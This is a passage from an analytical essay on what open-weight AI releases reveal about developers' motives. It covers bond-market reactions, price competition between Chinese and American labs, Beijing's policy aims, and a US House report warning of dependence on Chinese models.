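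Open and closed models differ in other ways, so the licence might not explain the pattern. Björkegren also split the releases by test score, distance from the frontier, and whether forecasters had come to expect general AI sooner, and split the open ones by whether they came from China. None of these explained the pattern as well as openness did.

Several things could explain why yields move differently after open and closed releases. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and if those companies borrow to do so, interest rates should rise. Investors may expect open models to produce faster growth or to spread the gains differently. They may think open models make catastrophe more likely. Or developers may tend to release the two kinds of model at different times for unrelated reasons, in which case the difference in yields would not be evidence about AI.

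That last possibility deserves more weight than the p-values suggest. The 47 windows total 1,457 trading days, but the period contains only about 700, so the average day falls in two windows. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 two days apart, and their windows share 29 of 31 days. The regression can separate the effects of such releases only by assuming that they simply add together. Much of the movement also came in the seven trading days before a release and then stopped. Either leaks or ordinary market news could explain this.

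Even if Björkegren's result is right, it concerns the effects of openness. A bond trader who expects companies to borrow more after a release does not need to know whether the developer published its model out of principle.

### How competitors responded

Competitors responded first to DeepSeek's prices. When DeepSeek's V2 lowered the price of using a language model in May 2024, Zhipu cut the price of one of its cheaper products within five days. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices too. Liang told Waves that this surprised him, because DeepSeek had set its price slightly above its costs, while the larger companies were selling at a loss. They apparently thought DeepSeek was trying to take their customers. Liang denied that this was his main purpose, but competitors have to respond to a low price whatever the reason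 for it.

After R1, some competitors copied its openness as well. Stanford HAI recounts that Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy, began to publish weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss seven months after R1. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks DeepSeek's fame showed Chinese startups how much an open release could help them attract investment and talent. If so, R1 made later releases less informative about developers' intentions, since a startup may now publish its model to meet investors' expectations, much as a worker in Spence's model may get a useless qualification to meet employers'.

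American companies responded to Kimi K3 mainly by releasing better models. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this.

In February 2026 Anthropic had already accused its Chinese competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. If the accusation is true, it is evidence about Moonshot's honesty but has little bearing on why Moonshot published the weights, because a company can give away a model for generous or selfish reasons however it obtained the training data.

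### What Beijing wants from open weights

For Chinese releases, outsiders have to consider the government's aims as well as the company's. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot announced K3. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," Xi said. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented this as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models.

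Webster thinks many people read too much into that line. Xi's next point was about security and control, and official Chinese documents regularly call for both development and security, even when the two conflict. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 national plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government supports open models for now but hasn't decided how to balance them against control. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reached a similar view.

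Earlier events support this more cautious reading. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot from publishing their models. Because it did not, Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable. He says they might also see benefits, since foreigners who build on Chinese models may think better of China or buy its cloud services, and cheap open models put pressure on expensive American ones. He doubts that officials worry much about dissidents, since they already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change their minds.

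Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* argues that Beijing has a more deliberate strategy of using open weights to protect China against American limits on computing, help its chip makers and spread its technical standards to poorer countries. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model. Beijing might in future set stricter rules for some models than for others.

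Fedasiuk (2026) predicted on October 1, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Five weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, after removing hacking data from its training. One release doesn't refute the forecast. A government that wanted both openness and control would hope for roughly this kind of model, open but with weakened hacking skills, though Moonshot might equally have chosen to remove the data without government influence.

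Government approval is therefore weak evidence about a developer's own goals. Beijing may tolerate a release because it serves national policy, while the company publishes it to attract customers. Liang reportedly told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent" if DeepSeek gets into trouble. He was trying to convince them he would manage the company's money carefully, so he had a reason to play down state support.

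### The House chairmen's report

The Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees treated open weights as direct evidence of China's intentions. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report that calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The accompanying announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says China is "Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted" to its models. Raleigh's (2026) opinion article, *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, had already made a similar accusation in July.

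The chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They argue that Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because state funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing support them. They believe China has now begun to seek returns from this strategy. Some new licences, such as Kimi K3's, require large commercial users to negotiate, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access.

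These documents are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want foreigners to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that companies release weights for that reason. Taboga notes that engineering efficiency, commercial strategy and public support can all lower a model's price, and that outsiders can't easily separate their effects. Moonshot also had an ordinary commercial reason to tighten its licence as its models improved. Zhipu kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3, so it can't charge large users of that model later.

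The investigation also gathered facts about three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The maker of Cursor had built on a Kimi model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

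The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The six-month estimate supports them, since a free model can still be expensive to replace. They also point out that a model is harder to trace than a radio, because people can rename it and build it into other products. But Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep working even if Alibaba raises its prices or Beijing bans exports, so Airbnb is safe from such pressure until it needs a newer version.

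More basically, the theory can explain almost anything China does. Publishing models counts as creating dependence, and stopping counts as exploiting it. Suppose one observer is 80% sure that Beijing uses open weights to create dependence, and another is only 20% sure. If Chinese developers are 90% likely to publish a given model whether or not Beijing has such a plan, another release gives neither observer a reason to change their estimate. Both would learn much more from evidence that Beijing had paid a company to publish a model the company would rather have sold.

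Other experts shared the chairmen's suspicion. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who said China was using "state policy and capital" to kill competition. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times had accused the committees of ulterior motives. Its article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it reflected fear of losing technological dominance. Each side attributed the other's behaviour to a national strategy it had already assumed.

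Officials can worry about Chinese models without deciding what the developers intend. According to China Economic Review's *US advisory says China’s open-source AI threatens US lead*, a US congressional advisory body warned of a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", in which wider use in industry produces data that improves the models. That advantage would exist even if every Chinese developer were public-minded. Many of the chairmen's twelve recommendations also don't depend on China's motives. An American company would benefit from a good domestic open model, and from knowing which models its suppliers use, even if Beijing had no plan.

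### Does openness make people trust a developer?

Nobody seems to have run a survey or experiment to test whether publishing weights makes people trust a developer more. Researchers could easily adapt Quek's experiments to do so. They would describe the same AI company to different groups, telling some that it had published its best model and others that it had kept that model closed, and then ask how likely the company was to put the public's interests before its own. Varying what the company lost by publishing would show whether people take that loss into account.

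Without such a test, usage is the nearest substitute, but a poor one. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier that can sign a contract, document how it handles data and accept legal liability, none of which comes with a downloaded file. Laws that oblige Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence make some customers even warier. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems two weeks after R1 came out, and the Czech government adopted a similar ban in July 2025. R1's openness evidently didn't reassure either government about the company.

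Open weights can let people use a model without trusting its developer. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the House chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Airbnb still has to consider faults or hidden behaviour in the model. But it doesn't need to believe that Alibaba has good intentions, so its decision to use Qwen isn't evidence that it believes this.
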